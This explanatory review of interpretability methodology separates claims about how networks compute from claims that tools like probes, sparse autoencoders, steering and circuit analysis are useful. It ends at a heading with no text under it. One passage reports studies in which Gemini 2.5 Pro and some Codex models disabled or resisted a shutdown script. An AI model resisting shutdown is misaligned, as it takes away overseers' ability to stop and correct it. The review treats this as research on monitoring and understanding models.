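# Separate standards of evidence for interpretability findings and for claims that interpretability tools are useful

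## What interpretability papers claim

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other modern AI. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, rather than writing its abilities by hand. The resulting network can translate or write code in ways its developers cannot trace. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what people hope to do by tracing them, such as monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour from the inside, and predict what it will do in untried situations. The paper defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

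Interpretability papers make descriptive claims and tool claims, and one kind can be true without the other. A descriptive claim is a statement about how a network represents or computes something. A tool claim is a statement that a method helps with a task such as detection, steering or auditing. A mixed paper makes both kinds of claim. Some researchers have proposed judging the two kinds by different tests.

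### The basic techniques

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Since a list of numbers is also a point in space, researchers talk about directions, which are fixed patterns across the 4,096 numbers. Any list contains more or less of a given pattern. Much of the field's work is based on the hope that concepts correspond to directions. Sharkey and colleagues report good support for this for some concepts, and evidence that it doesn't hold for all of them.

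A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to recover the label. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, warns that a model may carry information it never uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation as a combination of a few features. It draws these from a large learned set, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Researchers hope these features are easier to name than single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. However, the approximation loses some of the information in the activation. Sharkey and colleagues note that when an SAE with 16 million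 features was inserted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The remaining techniques change the network instead of just reading it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two different inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour, and its faithfulness is how much of that behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything else.

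### One finding, three statements

Take an invented finding. A team shows a language model several thousand factual statements and asks it twenty times whether each one is true. On some statements the twenty answers agree. On others they scatter, and the team calls the scatter doubt. It then trains a probe on the activations at a middle layer and finds a direction that is active when the model doubts a statement and quiet when it does not. From this the team might write any of the following:

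- Doubt can be read from the direction.
- The model uses the direction when it answers.
- A monitor built on the direction catches errors.

The claims about reading and use are descriptive claims, and the claim about the monitor is a tool claim. So far the team has evidence only for reading. To show use, it would have to change the activations along the direction and check that the answers change as predicted. To support the claim about the monitor, it would have to count the errors the monitor catches on a real task and compare that count with a simpler method's. *U-Space* (2026), a real project on uncertainty in language models, separates reading from use. It presents a token-by-token readout of uncertainty and then a separate steering experiment, because the readout alone does not establish any influence on what the model writes.

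Any of the three statements can be true while the other two are false, so none of them depends on the one before it.

A direction in a model's activations can carry information that the model does not use. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports something close to this in three open models. In one of them, a single direction tracked how often the model got a question right (a correlation of 0.80), although the prompt never mentioned confidence. When the model stated its confidence in words, the statement followed a different direction, almost perpendicular to the first. The model therefore appears to have a decent estimate of its own accuracy but not to use it when asked how sure it is.

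The angle between two probes is weak evidence about whether a model uses the directions they find. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. The most accurate probe had no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Copying the component of one person's activation along that probe's direction into the run for another person should have moved the model's answer towards the first person's decade, but the error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularised probe read the years less accurately, but the same intervention along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. The unregularised probe had put most of its weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, where a slight chance correlation can produce a large weight. Miao and Ungar regularised their probes, but they chose the strength of the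 penalty by how accurately the probes read, not by the effect of interventions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. They broke a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features and ablated the features in groups. Features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The gap persisted but narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9% over five resamplings of the data with a set of 23 features.

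A readable direction for doubt can also be a poor monitor for errors, because a model can be wrong without being in doubt. For example, a model that has seen Sydney mentioned next to Australia thousands of times might name it as the capital without any doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that detectors that read internal states did significantly worse on false answers that follow learned associations than on false answers that don't.

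Patching an activation can change a model's output even where probes recover the relevant information poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. They gave it a picture with two shapes and a copy with one of them deleted, then patched the activation of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. At the middle layers, this changed the model's count from one to two, even though that shape was in the same place in both pictures. Yet probes at that spot recovered the count poorly. At the final layers, probes were right more than 90% of the time, but patching had no effect. A doubt direction could behave like the activations at those middle layers. Pushing the model along it would make the answers more hesitant, but a monitor built on it would fail because its value on any one statement would carry little information.

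A real experiment similar to the use claim also had a positive result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and scaled the difference to about 3% of the normal size of an activation. Adding this vector made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often. However, the team sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may carry part of the decision to abstain as well as the doubt behind it. Even if it carries only the doubt, the steering experiment does not measure how many wrong answers a monitor would catch.

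A monitor can also work when both descriptive claims are false. Suppose the model is good at science and bad at history. A probe that detects only whether a question is about history will then predict errors fairly well, and its makers may believe it detects the model's doubt. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many published error predictors rely heavily on cues like the topic or whether the question is multiple-choice. Such a monitor catches errors on the data it was trained on, but tends to fail when the questions change.

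*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) presents a detector that flags answers the source documents do not support. It works by probing a second model that reads the finished answer. The paper measures the detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across four reader models, the probe scored 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six other models. The probe has no access to the model that wrote the answer, so it cannot be detecting that model's uncertainty.

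### Two comparisons

Positive results of either kind mean little without a comparison. For a tool claim, the comparison is a task baseline, meaning the result that a simpler or standard method achieves on the same task with the same resources. It shows whether the tool's result could have been achieved without looking inside the network. For the doubt monitor, the obvious baseline is to ask the model whether it is sure.

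In the Rathmayr study, asking the four reader models the question directly worked less well than probing them. Their answers scored between 0.42 and 0.73, each at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how a probe's score can mislead when nobody runs a simple method for comparison. HaluEval, a popular test set for detecting fabricated answers, puts the correct answer and the fabricated one together in the prompt. A crude comparison of the two texts, with no access to any model, scores 0.98 there. One probe on internal states scored 0.96, but the same method scored only 0.62 when the model had to answer freely.

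Probes also scored highest on a second test set, HaluBench, with 0.91, compared with 0.60 for asking the model to assess its own answer and 0.56 for the probability it gave to its own words. But the crude text comparison scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so the gain from access to the internals is closer to 0.14 than to the 0.31 gap between probes and self-assessment.

The amount of data also matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that nearly every method performed close to chance on RAGTruth, the test set that Rathmayr and colleagues used. This may be partly because Hussain and Kantarcioglu worked with 500 answers in all, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090.

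A null control tests a descriptive claim against a case in which the claimed structure should be absent, such as an untrained network with random weights. If a probe on that network's activations predicts the trained model's uncertainty as well as a probe on the trained model does, the signal came from the wording of the statements. The control rules out the possibility that the structure comes from the data, the network's architecture or the method itself rather than from what the network learned.

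Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had trouble with this check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on randomised copies of those models. It uses a common automatic score, in which one language model describes a feature in words and is tested on whether the description picks out the text where the feature is active. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The score did not reflect a difference in the features, which mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens in the random copies but became less tied to single tokens at later layers in the trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check that compares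 fully trained SAEs with random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72.

A paper that passes one comparison still needs to make the other. For example, a probe for doubt could fail completely on a random network, as it should, and still catch fewer errors than asking the model "are you sure?"

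### Who relies on which claim

Developers and auditors act on claims that a tool is useful. A company that believes in the doubt monitor may use it to screen the model's answers to customers and cut back on human checking. If the claim is wrong, the model's errors will reach those customers. Whether the direction represents doubt hardly matters to the company, at least until its customers start asking different questions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a given model, he would put his near-term trust in large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would fund interpretability as a long-term investment and to support that testing. Potts is enthusiastic about the field and advises its sceptics to "proceed claim by claim" instead of dismissing all of it.

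Other researchers build on descriptive claims, so a mistake in one can misdirect later work. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained a small network on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor of such sequences has to keep a running estimate of which state the process is in, and probes recovered that estimate from the network almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues were the first to test whether the network used this estimate. It did, but the most accurate probe's direction was almost at right angles (89.8 degrees) to the directions that controlled the output. Anyone who had assumed that this probe showed where the network keeps its estimate would have gone on to study the wrong part of the network.

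## Proposals to judge understanding and methods by different tests

Critics of interpretability asked for better evidence years before anyone proposed separate tests for descriptive claims and claims that a tool is useful. In 2020 two scientists at Facebook's AI laboratory asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, a standard that applies mainly to descriptive claims. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper asked for methods that engineers could use, which is mainly a test of usefulness. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind combined the two demands and specified which kind of work has to meet each one.

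### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field trusted intuition, and especially attractive pictures, too much. Their main example was the saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had reset all the parameters of some networks and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, which meant that these methods failed a null control. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no trained network. People also find edges important, so a map that highlights a cat's ears looks like a convincing explanation of how the network recognises cats.

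Morcos and Leavitt wanted researchers to write hypotheses that can fail, and they showed how by revising a bad one three times. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one feature, such as curves. The original version, that these neurons are the "foundation" of what a network does, is too vague for any result to contradict. The first revision is slightly better because it predicts that such neurons exist, which could turn out to be false. But finding some would show little, since a few might exist by chance. The second predicts that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy. The third predicts that ablating curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies more on directions that run across many neurons. If so, ablating the curve direction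 should do more damage than ablating the single neurons.

Ablating the neurons to check such a prediction is an example of causal validation, which tests a descriptive claim by changing the network's internals and checking for the predicted effect. The rival explanation makes the test more informative, because either result would count against one of the explanations.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They think causal research now comes closer to the 2020 standard, but that much of it still falls short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features can each seem to control the same behaviour. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", with the masculine article, and a neuron that causes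 it to choose "el". If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading would make the model biased. An ablation on those sentences would have the same effect under either reading, so causal validation can distinguish them only if the researchers choose inputs for which the two readings predict different results.

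Morcos and Leavitt also asked researchers to check that explanations help the people they are meant for. They cite an experiment in which saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images. This is close to a test of a tool claim, but the baselines Morcos and Leavitt had in mind were controls like the edge detector. They did not ask whether a simpler method would have helped those people more.

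### Methods that engineers can use

A hypothesis can meet the 2020 standard without being useful to anyone outside the field. In a series of posts, Casper argued that engineers should judge an interpretation by how useful it is, because nobody has a correct account of what a network computes to check it against. He also warned against holding different tools to different standards, and so an interpretability method should be compared with every other way of doing the same job.

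To gauge the state of the field, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. In his view, none of the four had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. One team had trained networks to give cleaner saliency maps and scored the maps numerically, but it compared them only with a random baseline and did not connect them to any practical use. Another wrote that its maps were "obviously" better than those of other methods, which was not obvious to Casper when he looked at the same pictures.

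Four papers are a small sample, and one fits the criterion badly. It proposed a formal logic for stating properties of models, and its only experiments measured how quickly a computer could check such statements about decision trees. Casper conceded that the paper was meant to develop new theory rather than offer a tool, but he still counted it as falling short. That judgment is fair only if usefulness is all that matters.

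Casper's own example of good evidence is closer to Morcos and Leavitt than his criterion suggests. A researcher generates a picture that strongly activates a neuron, and the picture looks like dogs, but this provides only a hypothesis about the neuron. The researcher then finds that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, which Casper considers too weak. Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of image, but does everything else as well as before. Casper accepts this result, but it causally validates a descriptive claim and would help only an engineer who wanted a network that can't recognise dogs. His list of worthwhile tests also mixes tests of understanding with tests of usefulness. It includes new predictions about unfamiliar inputs, edits that control what a system does, and simpler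 programs that can replace it.

### Methodology and understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, grew partly out of the team's disappointment with its own work. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how closely an SAE could reproduce a model's activations with few features. The reconstruction error fell, but the team could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It now recommends proxy tasks, objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly, such as detecting deception in future systems.

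The post distinguishes "methodology", which is insight into how best to solve a type of problem, from "understanding", which is insight into a phenomenon. For methodology, the team considers it crucial to compare with baselines, usually on a task that matters for safety. For understanding, it asks researchers to derive non-trivial predictions from their interpretation and check them. These categories correspond closely to tool claims and descriptive claims. The main difference is that the team sorts whole projects, rather than single claims, by their main contribution.

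A prediction is trivial if it would have come true even if the claim behind it were false. Suppose researchers claim to have found a vector that represents doubt in a model, and predict that steering with it will make the model answer "I don't know" more often. If they found the vector by searching for one with that effect, the prediction was bound to succeed. Its success is much better evidence if they found the vector without using the model's outputs.

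The same post separately divides projects into focused and exploratory ones, and both types can produce either kind of contribution. In a focused project, researchers start from a safety problem and a proxy task. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and look for a proxy task at the end.

The team's study of shutdown resistance, for example, is a focused project that contributes understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally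 resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models. An exploratory project can also contribute methodology, and the team gives the example of looking through large collections of transcripts to learn what such data is useful for.

If the standard of evidence depends on what a project contributes rather than how it began, a team can't avoid comparing its new detector with simpler ones by calling the work exploratory.

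The team also advises against validating a finding purely in terms of interpretability concepts. For example, a study might report that an SAE feature has causal effects and that the texts activating it suggest it represents the model's awareness of being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than an experiment in which a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The feature report assumes that SAE features mean what they appear to mean, which is doubtful because features from randomised networks can score about as well on automatic descriptions as those from trained networks. The experiment doesn't need that assumption, but it can still mislead because the vector may carry something besides awareness of the test.

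### The safety condition

According to the post, a contribution to understanding must offer an interpretation that is itself relevant to safety. The phenomenon being interpreted has to matter for safety, but the prediction that tests the interpretation can be about anything. Most researchers study models that are far from the future systems the team worries about, so their findings are rarely of direct use, but their evidence about which methods work does carry over. The team applies this to its own work, and rates its study of how models recognise familiar names as more valuable for what it showed about SAEs than about hallucination.

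This condition concerns how valuable a finding is to safety researchers, and a true finding can have little value to them. Suppose a paper thoroughly explained how a tiny network adds two numbers, and every prediction was confirmed. Under the team's rule, the paper would at best be a methodology contribution, and it would need to include a comparison with other methods. That requirement makes sense for a funder choosing between projects, but it is odd to impose it on a referee who only has to decide whether the explanation is correct.

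A commenter on the post objected to choosing research this way, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that trying to might have steered them away from the work. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but expects that the field already has too much of it because many researchers like it best. The team says that people who simply want to understand networks can worry less about the link to safety, but should still check their insights on objective tasks.

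### A base model that knows how but not when

One of the post's worked examples shows that a project may need some baselines and not others. Developers make a reasoning model by giving a base language model, which has mostly learned to continue text, extra training in working through problems in writing before it answers. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whose project the DeepMind team supervised, wanted to know what the extra training adds.

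They took text that a reasoning model had written and compared how the two models predicted each token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over a step. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well, so perhaps it was already able to backtrack but not to identify when to do so.

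They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model serves as a classifier, occasionally triggering a steering vector that makes the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. Signals about when to use the skill should not have helped much if the base model lacked it.

The team does not think it very important to compare KL divergence with other ways of finding differences between models. The researchers got their idea from KL divergence, and the idea would be no less true if another measure had led them to it faster. The comparison would be essential if they were presenting KL divergence as a new method for studying what training changes. The hybrid's performance does need to be compared with baselines.

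Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give the scores, for a more elaborate hybrid that can prompt several reasoning behaviours besides backtracking. On one set of maths problems, their largest base model got 61.1% right, the hybrid 81.8% and the matching reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore closed about 60% of the gap:

(81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1) ≈ 0.60

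The average was about 76% across three sets of problems and four reasoning models of different sizes. All four models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens.

They also tested deliberately broken versions of the hybrid, using one small and one large model. The intact hybrid closed about 77% of the gap in both. It closed only 20 to 28% when they chose the behaviour at random, and did worse than the base model alone when they replaced the steering vectors with random directions. Steering at random moments tests the claim about "when" most directly. With this change, the small hybrid did slightly worse than its base model, but the large one still closed 28% of the gap. Some of the large model's gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on good timing.

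These comparisons support a descriptive claim. Anyone proposing the hybrid as an inexpensive reasoning model would have to show that it outperforms prompting the base model or training it further. The hybrid would also be poorly suited to that use because it needs the reasoning model running alongside it the whole time.

Testing the idea on more models also narrowed it. When Venhoff and colleagues released the paper in October 2025, it covered four reasoning models. They closed up to 91% of the gap and suggested that reasoning models in general use abilities the base model already has. The 2026 version covers nine models, four of which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. For those four, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average. The researchers conclude that imitation teaches new skills, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing ones.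 They acknowledge that their steering vectors may have worked less well for these four models, which makes the low score harder to interpret than the high one.

### Actionability as a shared criterion

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) prefer one standard for the whole field. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight.

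Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to values, but they recommended no particular action, so Orgad and colleagues rate their paper low on both dimensions. Other researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing the facts a model has stored, and those methods rate high on both. Orgad and colleagues still consider exploratory work like Geva's essential to the field, and they do not dispute David Bau's point that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

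In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a problem they eventually want to solve, identify who could act on the results, propose concrete actions, and try them out on large models with realistic data. The last item, on measuring success, is to check whether the work beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds up in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations. For work that modifies a model's output, they also want evidence that intervening on the components named in an explanation has the predicted effects. They therefore ask for causal validation and a task baseline from the same piece of work, whereas Google DeepMind would first ask what the work contributes.

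Venhoff and colleagues hope their findings from the hybrid model will inform more efficient ways to get reasoning out of base models, but they don't describe or test such a method. On the actionability scale, that is a vague suggestion with no validation, while the DeepMind team considers the work a good understanding project that has passed its test.

Orgad and colleagues argue that even people who care only about understanding have a reason to want applications, because a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. That depends on why the application succeeded. If an error monitor worked only by spotting history questions, its success would not be evidence of this kind.

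The table shows what each proposal would require of the two kinds of claim.

| Proposal | Descriptive claim | Tool claim |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and Leavitt | A specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute, with null controls | Experiments on whether the explanation helps its intended users |
| Casper | Usefulness to an engineer, for example through correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs | Success on a practical task, in competition with any other method |
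| Google DeepMind | Non-trivial predictions that come true, about something relevant to safety | Comparison with baselines, usually on a task relevant to safety |
| Orgad and colleagues | A concrete action that follows from the finding, though exploratory work can do without one | Evidence that the action works and beats standard methods |

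## Testing a descriptive claim by intervention

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so a descriptive claim must be tested causally. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

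### Three levels of causal claim

Their running example is refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests.

To test for an association, researchers record activations at one layer on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then train a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe works, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as rude wording, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

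Researchers can test whether a model's layer affects refusal by replacing its activations with chosen values, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing the refusal rate with the usual one. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. They can't call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, since changes elsewhere might have the same effect, and they can't assume the result holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

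A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, after a model answers a harmful request, researchers might ask what change in its activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and to extend it to other prompts, they would need an account of how the network's parts depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims are very hard to verify. Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both give and withhold the same dose. But it is hard to decide what to hold fixed, since later components may react to the change, and to know which change in activations corresponds to an idea like "the model noticed the danger".

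### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network. A common formula for faithfulness uses three scores on the same task:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model, and 0 means it scores no better than a model with everything ablated. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

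Take an invented case in which the score is how strongly a model favours the right answer over a wrong one. The full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and circuit A 3.3:

(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

A second team then finds circuit B, which shares no components with A. It scores 3.23, so its faithfulness is 0.78.

Circuits A and B are each sufficient for most of the behaviour, so A's score didn't show that A was the only explanation or that it was necessary. To test whether A is necessary, the first team would have to ablate it and leave the rest of the model intact. The score might stay around 3.2 because circuit B would still be there. The two values also add up to more than 1, so they can't be each circuit's share of the behaviour in the intact model. Perhaps B takes over only when A is missing.

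Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions. They found that about half the claims they surveyed could be read as stronger than their evidence. They also point out that even a successful necessity test shows only that the average score falls without A. It doesn't establish that A was needed for one particular answer, which is a counterfactual claim.

### The indirect-object circuit

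Researchers found backup components in one of the first large circuits identified in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

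The team worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for Mary fell. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works roughly in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice.
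2. Other heads use this to turn the last group's attention away from John.
3. The last group, which the team named name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John. The full model averaged 3.56, which corresponds to giving Mary about 35 times the probability of John. The circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the performance. (This matches the ratio above only if a fully ablated model scores 0.)

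The team expected the behaviour to disappear when they ablated all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else, had begun copying the name. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The backup heads led the team to a stricter test, called completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave them with similar scores. This held for heads removed at random and for whole groups of heads. But when the team searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model had other ways of doing the task that the circuit didn't include.

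They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did much worse on the completeness tests with random heads and whole groups of heads. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete explanation.

The team's account led to a correct prediction. If the model works by finding the repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

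### What replaces an ablated component

Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages rather than zeros. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a head's usual average output, so removing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the task. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because every test sentence repeats a name and an average over those sentences would have kept that information. They averaged separately for each sentence pattern to keep the grammar intact.

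This choice can change a circuit's score a lot. Suppose the 0.80 for circuit A came from ablating with averages. With zeros, the fully ablated model might score 0 and the circuit 2.0, which gives 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.50. The 0.80 measures how well the circuit works when the rest of the model supplies average input, and the 0.50 measures how well it works when the rest supplies zeros, so neither is the circuit's true faithfulness.

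Both kinds of ablation test which components matter, but not what researchers think those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests both. Researchers first write down what information they think each component carries. They then replace the component's activation with one from a different input, chosen so that the two activations should be equivalent if the researchers are right. They replace activations outside the circuit with ones from random inputs. The explanation passes if the model performs as well as before.

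Wang and colleagues ran a small test of their hypothesis that the heads that detect repetition pass on mainly the position of the repeated name, rather than the name itself. Swapping in activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had almost no effect. Swapping in activations with the wrong position caused a large drop in performance, at least 88% of the drop from patching the heads that receive the signal.

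Scrubbing also replaces activations with ones from real inputs, whereas replacing them with zeros or averages puts the network in a state it would never normally reach. But scrubbing can still combine activations in a way that no real input does, and an explanation can pass the test because two of its errors cancel out.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching can also mislead when researchers replace one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden neurons and copies its input to its output. For an input x, the neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. Only the third neuron passes the input on. The first also holds x, but its weight of 0 disconnects it from the output. The second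 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its value is always 0.

Suppose the network is running on the input 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and researchers patch in values from a run on the input 5, where they were (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. Now they patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons instead, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs differ along this direction by 4/√2, so the patch adds that amount of it:

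(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as before, even though the third neuron hasn't changed. The first neuron supplied the difference between the runs, and the patch carried half of it into the dormant neuron. Researchers who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model's MLP layers, which sit between its attention layers, process each token separately. Each has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. The team used an optimiser to find the direction in the eighth MLP layer that best switched the model's answer when they patched it between sentences with the two names in opposite order. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer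 contributes little to the task. For comparison, the team repeated the search in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the team patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
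| The direction the optimiser found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is fully disconnected, so there the team removed the part that the name movers don't read.)

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction passes both checks, so the problem is not with patching directions in general.

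Another possible reading of the MLP result is that the layer represents the position of the names twice, in two ways that normally cancel out, so that patching one of them exposes a real signal. The team considers this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues replied that directions found by this kind of search still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That supports using the direction for steering, but not the descriptive claim that the MLP layer stores the position. The distinction also matters for methods that edit facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit to an MLP layer of a larger GPT-2 can make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by activating a dormant pathway,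 so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

### Many explanations for one network

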